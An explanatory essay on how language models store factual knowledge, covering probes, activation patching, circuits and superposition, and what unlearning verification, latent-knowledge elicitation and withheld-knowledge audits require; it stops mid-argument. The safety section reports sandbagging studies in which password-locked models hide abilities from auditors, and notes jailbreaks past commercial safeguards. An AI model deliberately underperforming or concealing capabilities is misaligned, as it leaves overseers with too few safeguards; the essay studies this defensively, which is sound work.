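# What AI safety needs from a general account of knowledge stored in language models

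## What does it mean for a language model to store knowledge?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Such a model can often give the capital of France or the founding year of the World Health Organization without consulting any document, so the information must be stored inside it. Training produces only a set of numbers, billions of them in a large model, which researchers call parameters or weights. The information a model holds in these numbers is its stored knowledge. Developers do not enter this knowledge by hand and mostly cannot say where in the model it is. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms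 it produces. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for those mechanisms by studying the numbers inside a network as well as its output. Several proposals for making AI systems safer depend on being able to determine what a model has and has not stored.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all of today's language models share one design, the transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then revises that vector in a series of layers. The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and the calculation starts again. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based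 Language Models* (2024) gives the revision at each layer as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the contribution of attention and $f_i^l$ that of the feed-forward network. The plus signs matter. A layer adds to the vector and does not replace it, so the hidden state is a running sum, which the field calls the residual stream.

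Attention moves information between tokens. Attention heads take in the hidden states at the current position and all earlier ones, while the feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position independently (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). So in the phrase "World Health Organization", only attention can let "World" and "Health" affect what the model computes at "Organization". Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). This makes them the obvious place to look for facts, but attention weights can hold facts too.

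A language model's weights stay the same whatever the user types, but its hidden states depend on the text and exist only while the model processes it.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) works through an idealised case of how a model's weights could store a fact, using the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head first copies the information "Michael" to the token "Jordan". An MLP then detects that the two occur together and sets a direction in the hidden state that represents the person. Further weights in the same MLP link that direction to others, such as "plays basketball", and add those to the hidden state. In the simplest version, a single weight holds the fact and is large enough for the first feature to activate the second. Real models spread their features over many neurons, so we shouldn't expect to find one weight that holds the fact. The example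 still shows that a stored fact is a standing disposition. It is present whatever text the model is processing, but it affects the hidden states only when something in the text triggers it.

### Three senses of "the model knows this"

The claim that a language model knows the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 could mean three things. The model has expressed knowledge of the year if it outputs 1948 when a user asks. It has decodable knowledge if a probe, a small model that learns to read one kind of information from hidden states, can recover 1948 while the larger model processes the question. It has stored knowledge if its weights hold the information, whether or not the model ever gives the answer or a probe finds it. Information that a model has but does not express is usually called latent knowledge.

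*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurement of a gap between the first two senses. The study put about 1,700 factual questions to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, drew 1,000 answers to each question, and used another language model to mark every answer right or wrong. It then paired each right answer with each wrong answer to the same question and compared how often different scoring methods ranked the right one higher. Some scores came from the model's outputs, such as the probability of producing the answer or of calling it true when asked to check it. Another came from a probe on the hidden states. The probe ordered more pairs correctly in every setting, by an average relative margin of 40% over the best output-based score.

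One test question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name, and the model Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Two of the six candidate answers were right, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma's answer probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of these pairs, and the probe did so in all eight. Gemma never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. In 9% of the questions, as in this one, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once.

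In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suspect that models can recall much of what looks hidden in some contexts but not others. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' answers. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They count it as known only if the model also answers four questions about it, two in each direction (which year for this organisation, which organisation for this year), each correctly more than half the time. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without reasoning first. If the researchers are right, a suitable prompt might recover at least some of the answers that Gekhman's probe finds. The two results are compatible, since a fact can be readable from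 the hidden states and still be recalled only in some contexts, but neither study establishes how often one explains the other.

A controlled experiment shows most plainly how the third sense differs from the other two. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, wrote a six-sentence biography for each, and trained small models on these from scratch. They then taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Models trained on one biography per person could recite the text but could hardly answer a question about it. In the companion paper on knowledge manipulation, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), accuracy in this case is 9.7%, against 96.6% when the training data had five differently worded biographies of each person with the sentences in shuffled order. The gap arose because varied training text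 led the model to attach the birthplace or employer to the hidden state of the person's name, as a nearly linear probe showed. Without varied text, the information was spread over the other words of the biography, and the probe could not recover most of it at the name.

A model whose training data mentioned the founding of the World Health Organization in only one sentence, repeated word for word, might be in the same condition. It would complete that sentence with 1948 but fail to answer the question correctly. The completion would be the only evidence that the fact is stored. Researchers don't observe storage directly, so they infer it from a test that the model passes. If a model fails both the question and the probe, the claim that it still has the knowledge requires a third test that it passes.

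A model can also output 1948 without having stored the date, either by inferring it from other stored information or by guessing that a large international body dates from soon after the war. If the year is in the prompt, a probe may well find it in the hidden states of a model whose weights contain nothing about the organisation.

### Tools for looking inside

To build a probe for founding years, a researcher would collect the hidden states that a model computes for many organisations, label each with the correct year, and fit a simple classifier to them, usually a linear one. The researcher would then test the probe on organisations that were not in its training data, because it may have learned the answers for those that were. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present in a form that is easy to read, and the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues say that,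 as a matter of principle, probes detect correlations and not causal variables. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that although probing between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks, drawing conclusions from its presence still requires care.

Activation patching is a way to test what a model's answer depends on. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes it as three runs. In the clean run, the model receives the question about the World Health Organization and answers 1948. In the corrupted run, the researcher spoils the input, for instance by replacing the name with a meaningless placeholder, and the model no longer gives that answer. In the third run, the researcher keeps the corrupted input but copies in one hidden state, or the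 output of one component, from the clean run. If 1948 returns, what was copied is enough to restore the answer. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) applies this method to small sets of attention heads and MLP neurons, each set selected for one fact and one way of asking. On the official languages of countries, in a 7-billion-parameter model, patching the selected set recovered between 69% and 102% of the accuracy lost to the corruption. Localisation means finding the components on which a fact depends, by this or similar methods.

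Both methods require a researcher to know in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to remove that requirement. Single neurons are poor units of analysis because most respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and to rebuild the original from that list. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one recognisable feature, such as "international organisations". By mid-2024 they had applied the method to models with billions of parameters. The method has defects that affect any claim about storage. The failure modes Barez and colleagues list include duplicate features, features that split into several, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

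A circuit is a subset of a model's components that carries out one task. One much-studied circuit identifies the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Researchers find circuits largely by patching components one at a time, then check whether the subset can perform the task when they disable the rest. Wang and colleagues report circuits for linguistic, commonsense and factual knowledge, some of which perform their task as well as the full model or better. A circuit explains the task researchers chose to study, but by itself it is little evidence of what else the same weights contain.

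### What a general account would state

Researchers have not agreed on a definition or a theory of knowledge in language models. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) found that they use the word "somewhat haphazardly". Some say a model knows a fact if it fills in one blank correctly, even though the same model may answer Berlin or Hamburg depending on how a question is worded. The paper matches five philosophical definitions to language models and reports a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, who disagreed about when a model knows something. Gekhman and colleagues wrote their own definition because they found no existing one that was well defined. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) proposes tacit knowledge, a structure inside the model that causally explains its behaviour without containing any explicit statement.

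As a working definition, a general account of stored knowledge is a theory that specifies which kinds of knowledge it covers, where the model stores that knowledge and in how many copies, when the model uses it, what would count as its absence, and whether these answers hold for other models.

Most evidence so far concerns facts that can be written as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (World Health Organization, founding year, 1948). Elhelo and colleagues study only facts of this form, mostly well-known ones. Knowing how to carry out a laboratory procedure or find a flaw in a program does not obviously fit this form, and anyone offering an account that covers only triplets would have to state that limit.

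Wang and colleagues set out two rival hypotheses about where a language model stores knowledge. One places it in separate regions, such as particular MLPs or attention heads. The other places it in the connections between components, as in the account of factual recall in which MLPs add information about the subject, information about the relation moves to the last token, and later attention heads extract the answer. A separate question is how many copies of a fact the model stores. When Elhelo and colleagues disabled the components they had selected for one fact in one question format, accuracy on that combination fell by 29–89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. So the weights used to answer "In which year did it begin?" may differ from those used to answer a multiple-choice version. This is evidence against a single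 shared store, but, as Elhelo and colleagues point out, it does not establish the number of copies. Their masks may also miss parameters that contribute.

An account of how models use stored knowledge would predict when a stored fact reaches the output. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones, but directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, against 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. They also found that reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models built for such reasoning had encoded but could not recall directly. Elhelo and colleagues found a possible mechanism: written-out reasoning seems to draw on the weights for other question formats, so a model can partly work around damage to the weights for one format. These are patterns in averages, and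 we cannot yet use them to predict whether a given model will produce a given fact in a given conversation.

Absence is the hardest of the five to establish, because one success shows that the information is there, but no number of failures shows that it isn't. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if a single prompt succeeds, and they concede that their prompts may miss some encoded facts. Someone who tested Allen-Zhu and Li's models with only the questions and the probe at the name would have wrongly concluded that the models had stored nothing from most of the biographies. A general account would specify which failures, taken together, are enough to show absence, or identify a property of the weights that only a model without the fact could have.

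*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) notes that encodings in parameters belong to one model, and that the next generation has to form them afresh. Some regularities might still hold across models. Elhelo and colleagues found the separation by question format in all four models they examined, from two families. Other quantities vary a great deal. Gekhman and colleagues measured a gap between probe and output of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, two models of similar size, and the researchers do not know why the gaps differ. Size is a further obstacle to generalizing. The probing and patching experiments described above need the weights, and they used models of at most 27 billion parameters. Calderon and colleagues could include GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro because their tests need only the models' answers.

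## Which safety goals depend on knowing what a model stores?

Three safety goals seem to call for a theory of what a model's weights hold, because the model's ordinary answers are not enough for any of them. The first is verifying unlearning, in which a developer has to show that the knowledge it tried to remove from a model is gone. The second is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting the model's own best answer to a question that nobody can check. The third is detecting withheld knowledge, in which an auditor who suspects that a model is withholding something has to find it without knowing what it is. But the claims behind these goals differ in logical form, and a general account of storage would help with some much more than with others.

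### The claim behind each goal

Let F be the forget set, the facts that a developer wants to remove. Let C be all the conditions under which someone might get a fact back out of the model, including every wording of a question, every answer format and every later round of training. The claim that unlearning has succeeded is then

$$\text{for every } f \in F \text{ and every } c \in C,\ \text{the model does not yield } f \text{ under } c$$

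One pair of a fact and a condition is enough to refute this, but a thousand failed attempts to find such a pair don't prove it, because each attempt tests only one pair and C is infinite.

C also needs a limit, because a claim that covered all further training would be false of every model. Anyone can teach a model that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 by training it on a sentence that says so. A workable claim covers only training on data that omits the fact, or compares how fast the model relearns the fact with how fast a model that never had it would learn it.

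Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, put the claim into measurable form. They write $V_{p,a,h}$ for the influence that the target information still has, where $p$ is a path by which it could come out, $a$ is the access or method of attack that a tester uses, and $h$ is the time since the unlearning. The model passes if

$$V_{p,a,h} \le \epsilon_p, \qquad Q_h \ge \eta, \qquad D_h \le \kappa$$

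for every path, condition and time on the testers' list. $Q_h$ measures how useful the model still is, $D_h$ measures unintended change to other knowledge, and the testers fix all the thresholds before they judge the result. A pass supports the claim only for what they tested. A missing test leaves the claim unsupported, and the testers cannot turn a failure into a pass by declaring the failed component out of scope. The formula replaces C, which nobody can exhaust, with a finite list. A theory of storage could supply what the formula lacks, a reason to believe that the list is complete.

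The condition on $D_h$ is easy to neglect. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that standard benchmarks check for damage with questions on topics far from the unlearned subject. A model can therefore lose much of its safe knowledge of closely related topics and still score high on a general knowledge test.

Another standard, exact unlearning, doesn't rely on prompts. It requires the new weights to follow the same probability distribution as weights trained from scratch without the chosen data. This suits a request to delete one person's records, but it works badly for hazardous knowledge because, as Xu and colleagues note, a fact or an ability may come from records that nobody has identified. In *Unlearning Imperative*, Kang, Bui and colleagues (2025) distinguish evaluating an unlearning method, which means measuring how well it meets its objectives, from verifying it,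 which means certifying the result with a bounded guarantee. They found no widely accepted standard for either.

Even so, there is official interest in such a guarantee. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a research agenda whose priorities include methods to durably remove dangerous knowledge from openly released models, and tests to confirm that nobody can easily train it back in. The agenda came out of a meeting hosted by Singapore, and more than 100 people from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society contributed to it.

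Eliciting latent knowledge concerns one question at a time. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a model that reads weather reports and has to say whether the sun was shining, which the reports do not record. If $b(q)$ is the model's own best answer to a question $q$ and $r(q)$ is the answer it reports, the claim is that $r(q) = b(q)$. Establishing this does not require a list of the facts the model stores or proof that any fact is absent. But people who cannot check an answer cannot tell a right one from a plausible wrong one, so they cannot recognise a success. They have to test the method on questions they can check, and they need a reason to expect it to carry over to the rest. Friedl and colleagues prove that training feedback based on behaviour alone cannot guarantee that it will. An honest answer will also be wrong if the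 model's belief is wrong. Respondents to *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked about research priorities in AI reliability and security, rated eliciting latent knowledge and seven other areas as highly important but not tractable in two years with $10 million.

An auditor can prove that a model is withholding knowledge by finding one example. An auditor who finds none usually wants to clear the model, which is harder because it requires showing that the model withholds nothing among everything it might have learned. Unlike in unlearning, the auditor has no forget set that specifies which knowledge to test for.

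Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied a more limited version of this problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They gave auditors a group of models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability, and the auditors could not reliably identify those models. These auditors knew which evaluations to look at, but an auditor searching for an unknown secret would not. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so if a model conceals an ability, they may release it with too few.

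Taylor and colleagues also mention that sandbagging can happen by accident. A developer may try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it, so the model underperforms on tests of that ability. If the developer doesn't verify that the unlearning worked, an auditor later has to find the knowledge the model still withholds.

### What tests can establish

A single correct answer proves that a model has knowledge only if the test did not supply the answer and the model was unlikely to guess it. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that knows nothing gets about a quarter right, so one correct answer is weak evidence. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that some evaluations put new information into the model and so overstate what it had kept. The paper also found that whether unlearning appeared to have worked depended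 on whether testers let the model write freely, took the most probable answer letter, or took the most probable answer text.

Failing to find knowledge in a model proves much less than finding it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) ranks checks of a model's output as the weakest level of assurance, since models can pass them while their hidden states still carry traces of the supposedly forgotten content. The paper recommends examining the hidden states directly, which it compares to auditing a program's source code instead of only trying to break in from outside. This gives stronger evidence, but a fact can still be stored in the weights without leaving a trace in any hidden state the auditor collected.

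A tester might settle for a statistical claim. Suppose that the forget set holds 1,000 hazardous facts, and that testing each one properly takes experts a good deal of time. They draw 50 at random, test them, and find none. If a share $p$ of the 1,000 had survived, the chance that all 50 draws would miss the survivors is about $(1-p)^{50}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

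$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

So up to about 6% of the facts, or roughly 60, could remain. The exact figure is slightly lower because the experts never draw the same fact twice. A tighter bound needs many more tests. Ruling out ten remaining facts with the same confidence takes about 260 tests, and ruling out a single one takes 950, because a sample of $n$ facts misses any given fact with probability $1 - n/1000$.

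Whether it is acceptable for 60 facts to survive depends on what those facts are. The number may not matter much if they are trivia about a public figure, but it does matter if any one of them could supply the missing step in a dangerous procedure.

The calculation also assumes that the sample is random. If the 50 facts come from a published benchmark that the developer used to tune the unlearning method, they are the ones most likely to be gone, and the result is weak evidence about the other 950. Even a random sample provides no evidence about hazardous facts missing from the list. The model may also never have known some of the facts. Xu and colleagues note that this distorts measures of success, and they want testers to confirm that the target knowledge was present before unlearning.

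The assumption that the test always finds a fact that is still in the weights is more damaging. If the test finds such a fact only with probability $s$, the experts have bounded the product $ps$, and the bound on $p$ becomes $0.058/s$. With a test that works half the time, up to about 116 of the 1,000 facts could remain, and with one that works a tenth of the time, up to about 580 could. Once $s$ falls below about 6%, all 1,000 could still be in the weights.

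The misses are also unlikely to be independent. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can use different weights for different question formats, so an unlearning method might damage the weights used for direct questions but not those used for sentence completion. A test made up of direct questions would then miss every fact for the same reason, and the experts would learn no more from 950 tests than from 50.

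To estimate $s$, researchers can train invented facts into a model, hide them, and count how many the test recovers. The estimate applies to real hidden facts only if they are as easy to find as the planted ones. Taylor and colleagues raise this doubt about their own models, which they trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Full performance may be easier to elicit from these models than from models that underperform without having been trained to. A theory that specified how many copies of a fact a model stores, and under what conditions it uses each one, would provide a better-grounded estimate. For withheld knowledge, the theory would have to do more, because there is no list of facts to sample from.

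### Goals that need less

Much safety work can go ahead without knowing what a model stores. *Our Research Agenda*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a collection of requests for help with crime, many of them reworded several times. The institute runs these on different models and has another language model grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. Developers can use the results to improve refusals. The grades depend only on how the model responds, so the institute doesn't need to know where, or even whether, the model stores the answer.

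Refusals often fail. The Singapore AISI document cites a competition that found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. A company that runs its model on its own servers can respond by retraining the model or blocking an account. It loses that option once it publishes the weights, because users can then remove the refusals. Knowing what the weights contain therefore matters far more for open models than for closed ones.

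Monitoring for a known topic also requires little knowledge of what a model stores. A filter on the conversation text needs examples of the topic and a measured error rate. A probe on the hidden states needs the topic to be decodable from them while the model is processing it. Neither monitor has to find knowledge that the model stores but is not currently using.

Testers can show that a model has a capability by eliciting it, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model lacks it. UK AISI found that quick automated tests often miss the upper limit of a model's cyber abilities, so it also has teams of cyber and AI specialists work with the model to see how far they can take it. A more skilled team might still succeed where these specialists fail. The Singapore AISI document calls the worst behaviour that testers find a lower bound on the worst case, and says that current tests cannot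 rule out a given harmful capability. It also reports that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse from their own evaluations. A developer in this position can add safeguards without first settling what the model knows.

The table compares these goals. Its third column uses short names for the five parts of a general account: kinds, location and copies, use, absence, and validity for other models.

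| Goal | Claim | Parts of a general account it uses | Weaker evidence that would do | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying unlearning | No fact in the forget set comes back under any prompt, format or permitted training | Location and copies; absence; kinds, if the target includes skills | For a closed model, failure of a broad set of attacks that testers declared beforehand | A false pass leaves hazardous knowledge in circulation, irreversibly if the weights are public; removing too much destroys safe knowledge nearby |
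| Eliciting latent knowledge | The reported answer to this question is the model's own best answer | Use; kinds | Success on similar questions that people can check, perhaps only later | People act on a plausible wrong answer and do not notice |
| Detecting withheld knowledge | The model keeps something back or, to clear it, keeps nothing back | All five | One find, to raise an alarm; for a known task, training that brings out full performance | A miss leads to weak safeguards; a false alarm delays a harmless model |
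| Refusing known requests | The model declines requests of this kind | None | Tests of behaviour, with repairs after each failure | Some harmful answers; refusals of legitimate requests |
| Monitoring a known topic | The monitor notices the topic when it comes up | Use, if the monitor reads hidden states; otherwise none | Error rates on labelled examples | Missed misuse; suspicion of innocent users |
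| Measuring a capability by elicitation | The model can do at least this much | None | One demonstrated success | Developers underestimate the upper limit |

The entry for withheld knowledge is "all five" because we have no list of what a model might be withholding. An account that covered only facts about people and places could not show that a model isn't hiding a skill. An account established on models that researchers had trained to keep secrets would also have to hold for models not trained that way.

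Taylor and colleagues provide the weaker evidence for a known task. They restored their underperforming models to full performance by training them on one correct demonstration. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so it worked better for measuring an ability than for proving that a model had concealed it.

### Abilities built from harmless knowledge

A model might be unsafe even if we could verify perfectly that it had unlearned the forget set. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge, which is typically local information such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields. A model that has unlearned a particular way of breaking into software may be able to work it out again from basic programming concepts, which no developer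 would want to remove.

As a harmless example, suppose a model has unlearned the year the World Health Organization was founded, and its weights no longer contain that fact in any form. If the model still knows that the organisation marked its 75th anniversary in 2023, it can subtract and answer 1948. An account of the model's stored facts would correctly list the founding year as absent, but the model would still give the right answer. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the anniversary and every other fact that implies the year, or else remove the ability to subtract.

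An account of stored facts could help with such cases if someone has already named the dangerous conclusion to look for. Researchers could work out which facts lead to that conclusion and check whether the model has them. They would also have to know which inferences the model can make and how many it can chain together, especially when it reasons in writing before answering. An account of single facts would not include this information. For dangers that nobody has named, researchers would have to examine every combination of facts for a dangerous conclusion. This is infeasible, because a thousand harmless facts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

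A deployed model may not need to store all the information it uses. Xu and colleagues point out that in systems with search tools, document stores or long-term memory, the target information can persist outside the model, so evidence about the weights is not enough to determine what the whole system can do.

Developers also could not decide whether to remove a fact just by knowing how a model stores it, because the same fact can be useful to one person and dangerous in the hands of another. Barez and colleagues note that detailed knowledge of a security flaw is useful to a professional defending a system and dangerous in other hands. A model that loses this knowledge may also become worse at noticing similar flaws.

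Barez and colleagues argue mostly on general grounds and do not measure how often models rebuild abilities they have unlearned, so their argument establishes less than it may seem to. Rebuilding is surely harder in some cases than in others. The anniversary example takes one step of arithmetic, whereas a laboratory procedure may depend on practical details that a model could not work out from textbook facts. Removing such details could make misuse slower and less reliable, which is useful for some purposes even if misuse remains possible.

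They recommend using unlearning to delete identifiable data, with privacy requests as the most promising application, and looking for other ways to control capabilities. One option is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which the Singapore AISI document describes as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open model. The developer then doesn't have to determine whether unlearning left a hidden copy behind. However, a model that was never trained on a dangerous text may still be able to reconstruct part of its content by combining harmless ones.

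## What have circuit studies shown about how models recall facts?

Research on circuits for factual recall has mostly used sentences that lack their last word, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". These studies call the object of the fact, here Apple, the attribute. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups worked out how fairly small models complete such sentences, and their account still guides the field. Later studies have kept its outline but weakened the case for the common conclusion that each fact has a place in the weights where someone could find and remove it.

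### Causal tracing and the three-stage picture

The account starts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, describe the procedure and repeat it on newer models. The researcher corrupts the input by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, then restores one hidden state, or one attention or MLP output, at a single token and layer. The indirect effect of the restored piece is the probability that the right answer $o$ regains:

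$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{noise},\ h_i^l \text{ restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noise}}(o)$$

Repeating this for every token and layer, and averaging over many facts, gives a map of where restoring helps most. In GPT models, early MLP layers had a large effect at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues took this to be where the model retrieves stored information about the subject, and used such maps to choose which weights to change when editing a fact.

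*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how information gets from the name to the end of the sentence, which the map does not show. It studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using about 1,200 sentences for each. This and later work suggest that recall has three stages.

First, attention in the earliest layers combines information from the name's tokens at the position of the last one. It copies information about "Beats" to the position of "Music", so that a single hidden state can represent the company. The clearest evidence for this stage comes from the study of athletes' names described below.

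Second, early MLP layers add attributes of the subject to that hidden state, before the model has processed the words that specify which attribute to recall. Geva and colleagues converted hidden states into words, using the step the model normally applies after its last layer. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's highest-scoring words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They also counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last token of the name, this share rose through the layers to nearly half, far more than at other positions. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero reduced the share by about 88% in GPT-2, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

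Third, attention in later layers extracts the attribute that completes the sentence. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, such as "is owned by", lowered it by 35–45%, with the effect in earlier layers. So the relation reaches the last token first and works like a query on the subject. In 68% of the sentences, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 added an update to the last token that had the final answer as its top-ranked word. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's hidden state, so attention was selecting the answer rather than just copying the top-ranked word.

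Some of a model's factual knowledge seems to lie in the attention heads that extract it, as well as in the MLPs. Geva and colleagues found that in 30% of GPT-2's extractions and 39% of GPT-J's, the weights of a single attention head were enough to link the subject to the attribute. People who summarize this work often leave this out and say that MLPs store facts and attention moves them. The method used to convert hidden states into words is also only approximate, especially in early layers.

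The second stage does not look the same in every model either. Choe and colleagues tested 17 models on 100 facts each. Most GPT and Llama models fitted the earlier account, but in Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. Other tests gave conflicting results. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, corrupting the most important attention layers removed only 8% of the effect, whereas corrupting the most important MLP layers removed 84%. The researchers think the corruption test underrates attention, because information can flow around a blocked layer. A third test, which set outputs to zero, again indicated that attention was important. We can conclude that early attention contributes to recall in Qwen, but hardly that it matters more than the MLPs, because the results depend so much on the choice of test. The researchers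 do not know why the model families differ.

### Several mechanisms that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined the third stage more closely, mainly in the open model Pythia 2.8B. They found that several components each raise the scores of a range of words, and the right word scores highest because their contributions overlap there, so no single component has to pick it out. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of related words, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads attend to "country" and raise many country names, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do some of both, and MLPs raise many words that fit the relation.

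Invented numbers show why adding weak contributions works. Suppose that only three words are possible, that the subject heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and that the relation heads add 1.5 to "Italy" and "Spain". The model turns a score $s$ into a probability in proportion to $e^s$. The subject heads alone would give "Italy" 47%, and the relation heads alone would give it 45%. Together they give

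$$P(\text{Italy}) = \frac{e^{3.5}}{e^{3.5} + e^{2} + e^{1.5}} \approx 0.74$$

One sign that real models work this way is that subject heads act even when their contribution is irrelevant. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head in Pythia still raises the score of "basketball".

Chughtai and colleagues conclude from this that a circuit can pass every test its discoverers set and still omit components that contribute to the answer. For example, the researchers who found the circuit for sentences about Mary and John measured the difference between the two names' scores. That measure cancels out whatever raises both scores equally, including the mechanism that makes the model expect a name at all. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not everything the model does with the sentence.

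### Fact Finding and the lookup inside the MLP layers

The studies so far identify the layers and heads that take part in recall. In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain the second stage neuron by neuron. They chose facts because they expected fact recall to involve superposition, and they wanted to understand one real example of it.

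Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A hidden state in Pythia 2.8B has 2,560 numbers, so it can hold only 2,560 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these extra directions, with some interference between features. The smallest example is three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which is enough to identify it. If all three are present, they cancel out to zero. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, such as facts about different people, because a model never has to recall Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's sport at the same token. There are also always more facts to learn, so packing them tightly is useful.

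The experiment used about 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave one example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, and then asked for the athlete's sport in the same form. The Google DeepMind team kept only athletes for whom Pythia 2.8B put more than half its probability on the correct sport, and concedes that this filter may let in lucky guesses. Random guessing among the three sports would be right for about 333 of 1,000 athletes whose sports the model had not learned, though requiring high confidence should exclude many of these guesses.

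The team then simplified the model step by step and checked how often the remainder still gave the right sport. It first replaced everything from layer 16 onwards at the name's last token with a fixed linear reader, built from the weights of one attention head and the weights that produce the output words. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. Next it removed the text before the name, and all attention from layer 2 onwards. With enough MLP layers left in place accuracy was still 94%, and with nothing after layer 6 it was 85%. What remained was a circuit of three parts:

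1. Layers 0 and 1 collect the tokens of the name at its last token. For names of two tokens, the result is close to a plain sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.
2. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a hidden state from which a linear reader can tell the sport.
3. Attention from the end of the sentence reads the sport and raises the matching word.

This agrees with Geva and colleagues' broader account, and it also shows that the name alone triggers the lookup, whether or not anyone has asked about sport.

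The second part is where the explanation stopped. A sum of two name vectors is a poor basis for a lookup. Suppose a linear reader gives each first name a score $a$ and each surname a score $b$, and reports basketball when the total is above zero. It has to report basketball for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, so

$$(a_{\text{Michael}} + b_{\text{Jordan}}) + (a_{\text{Tim}} + b_{\text{Duncan}}) > 0$$

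The totals for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan are made up of the same four numbers, so at least one of those totals must also be above zero. The reader would then output basketball for someone who may not play it. To avoid this error, the MLPs have to respond to the combination of first and last name, and the question was how they do so.

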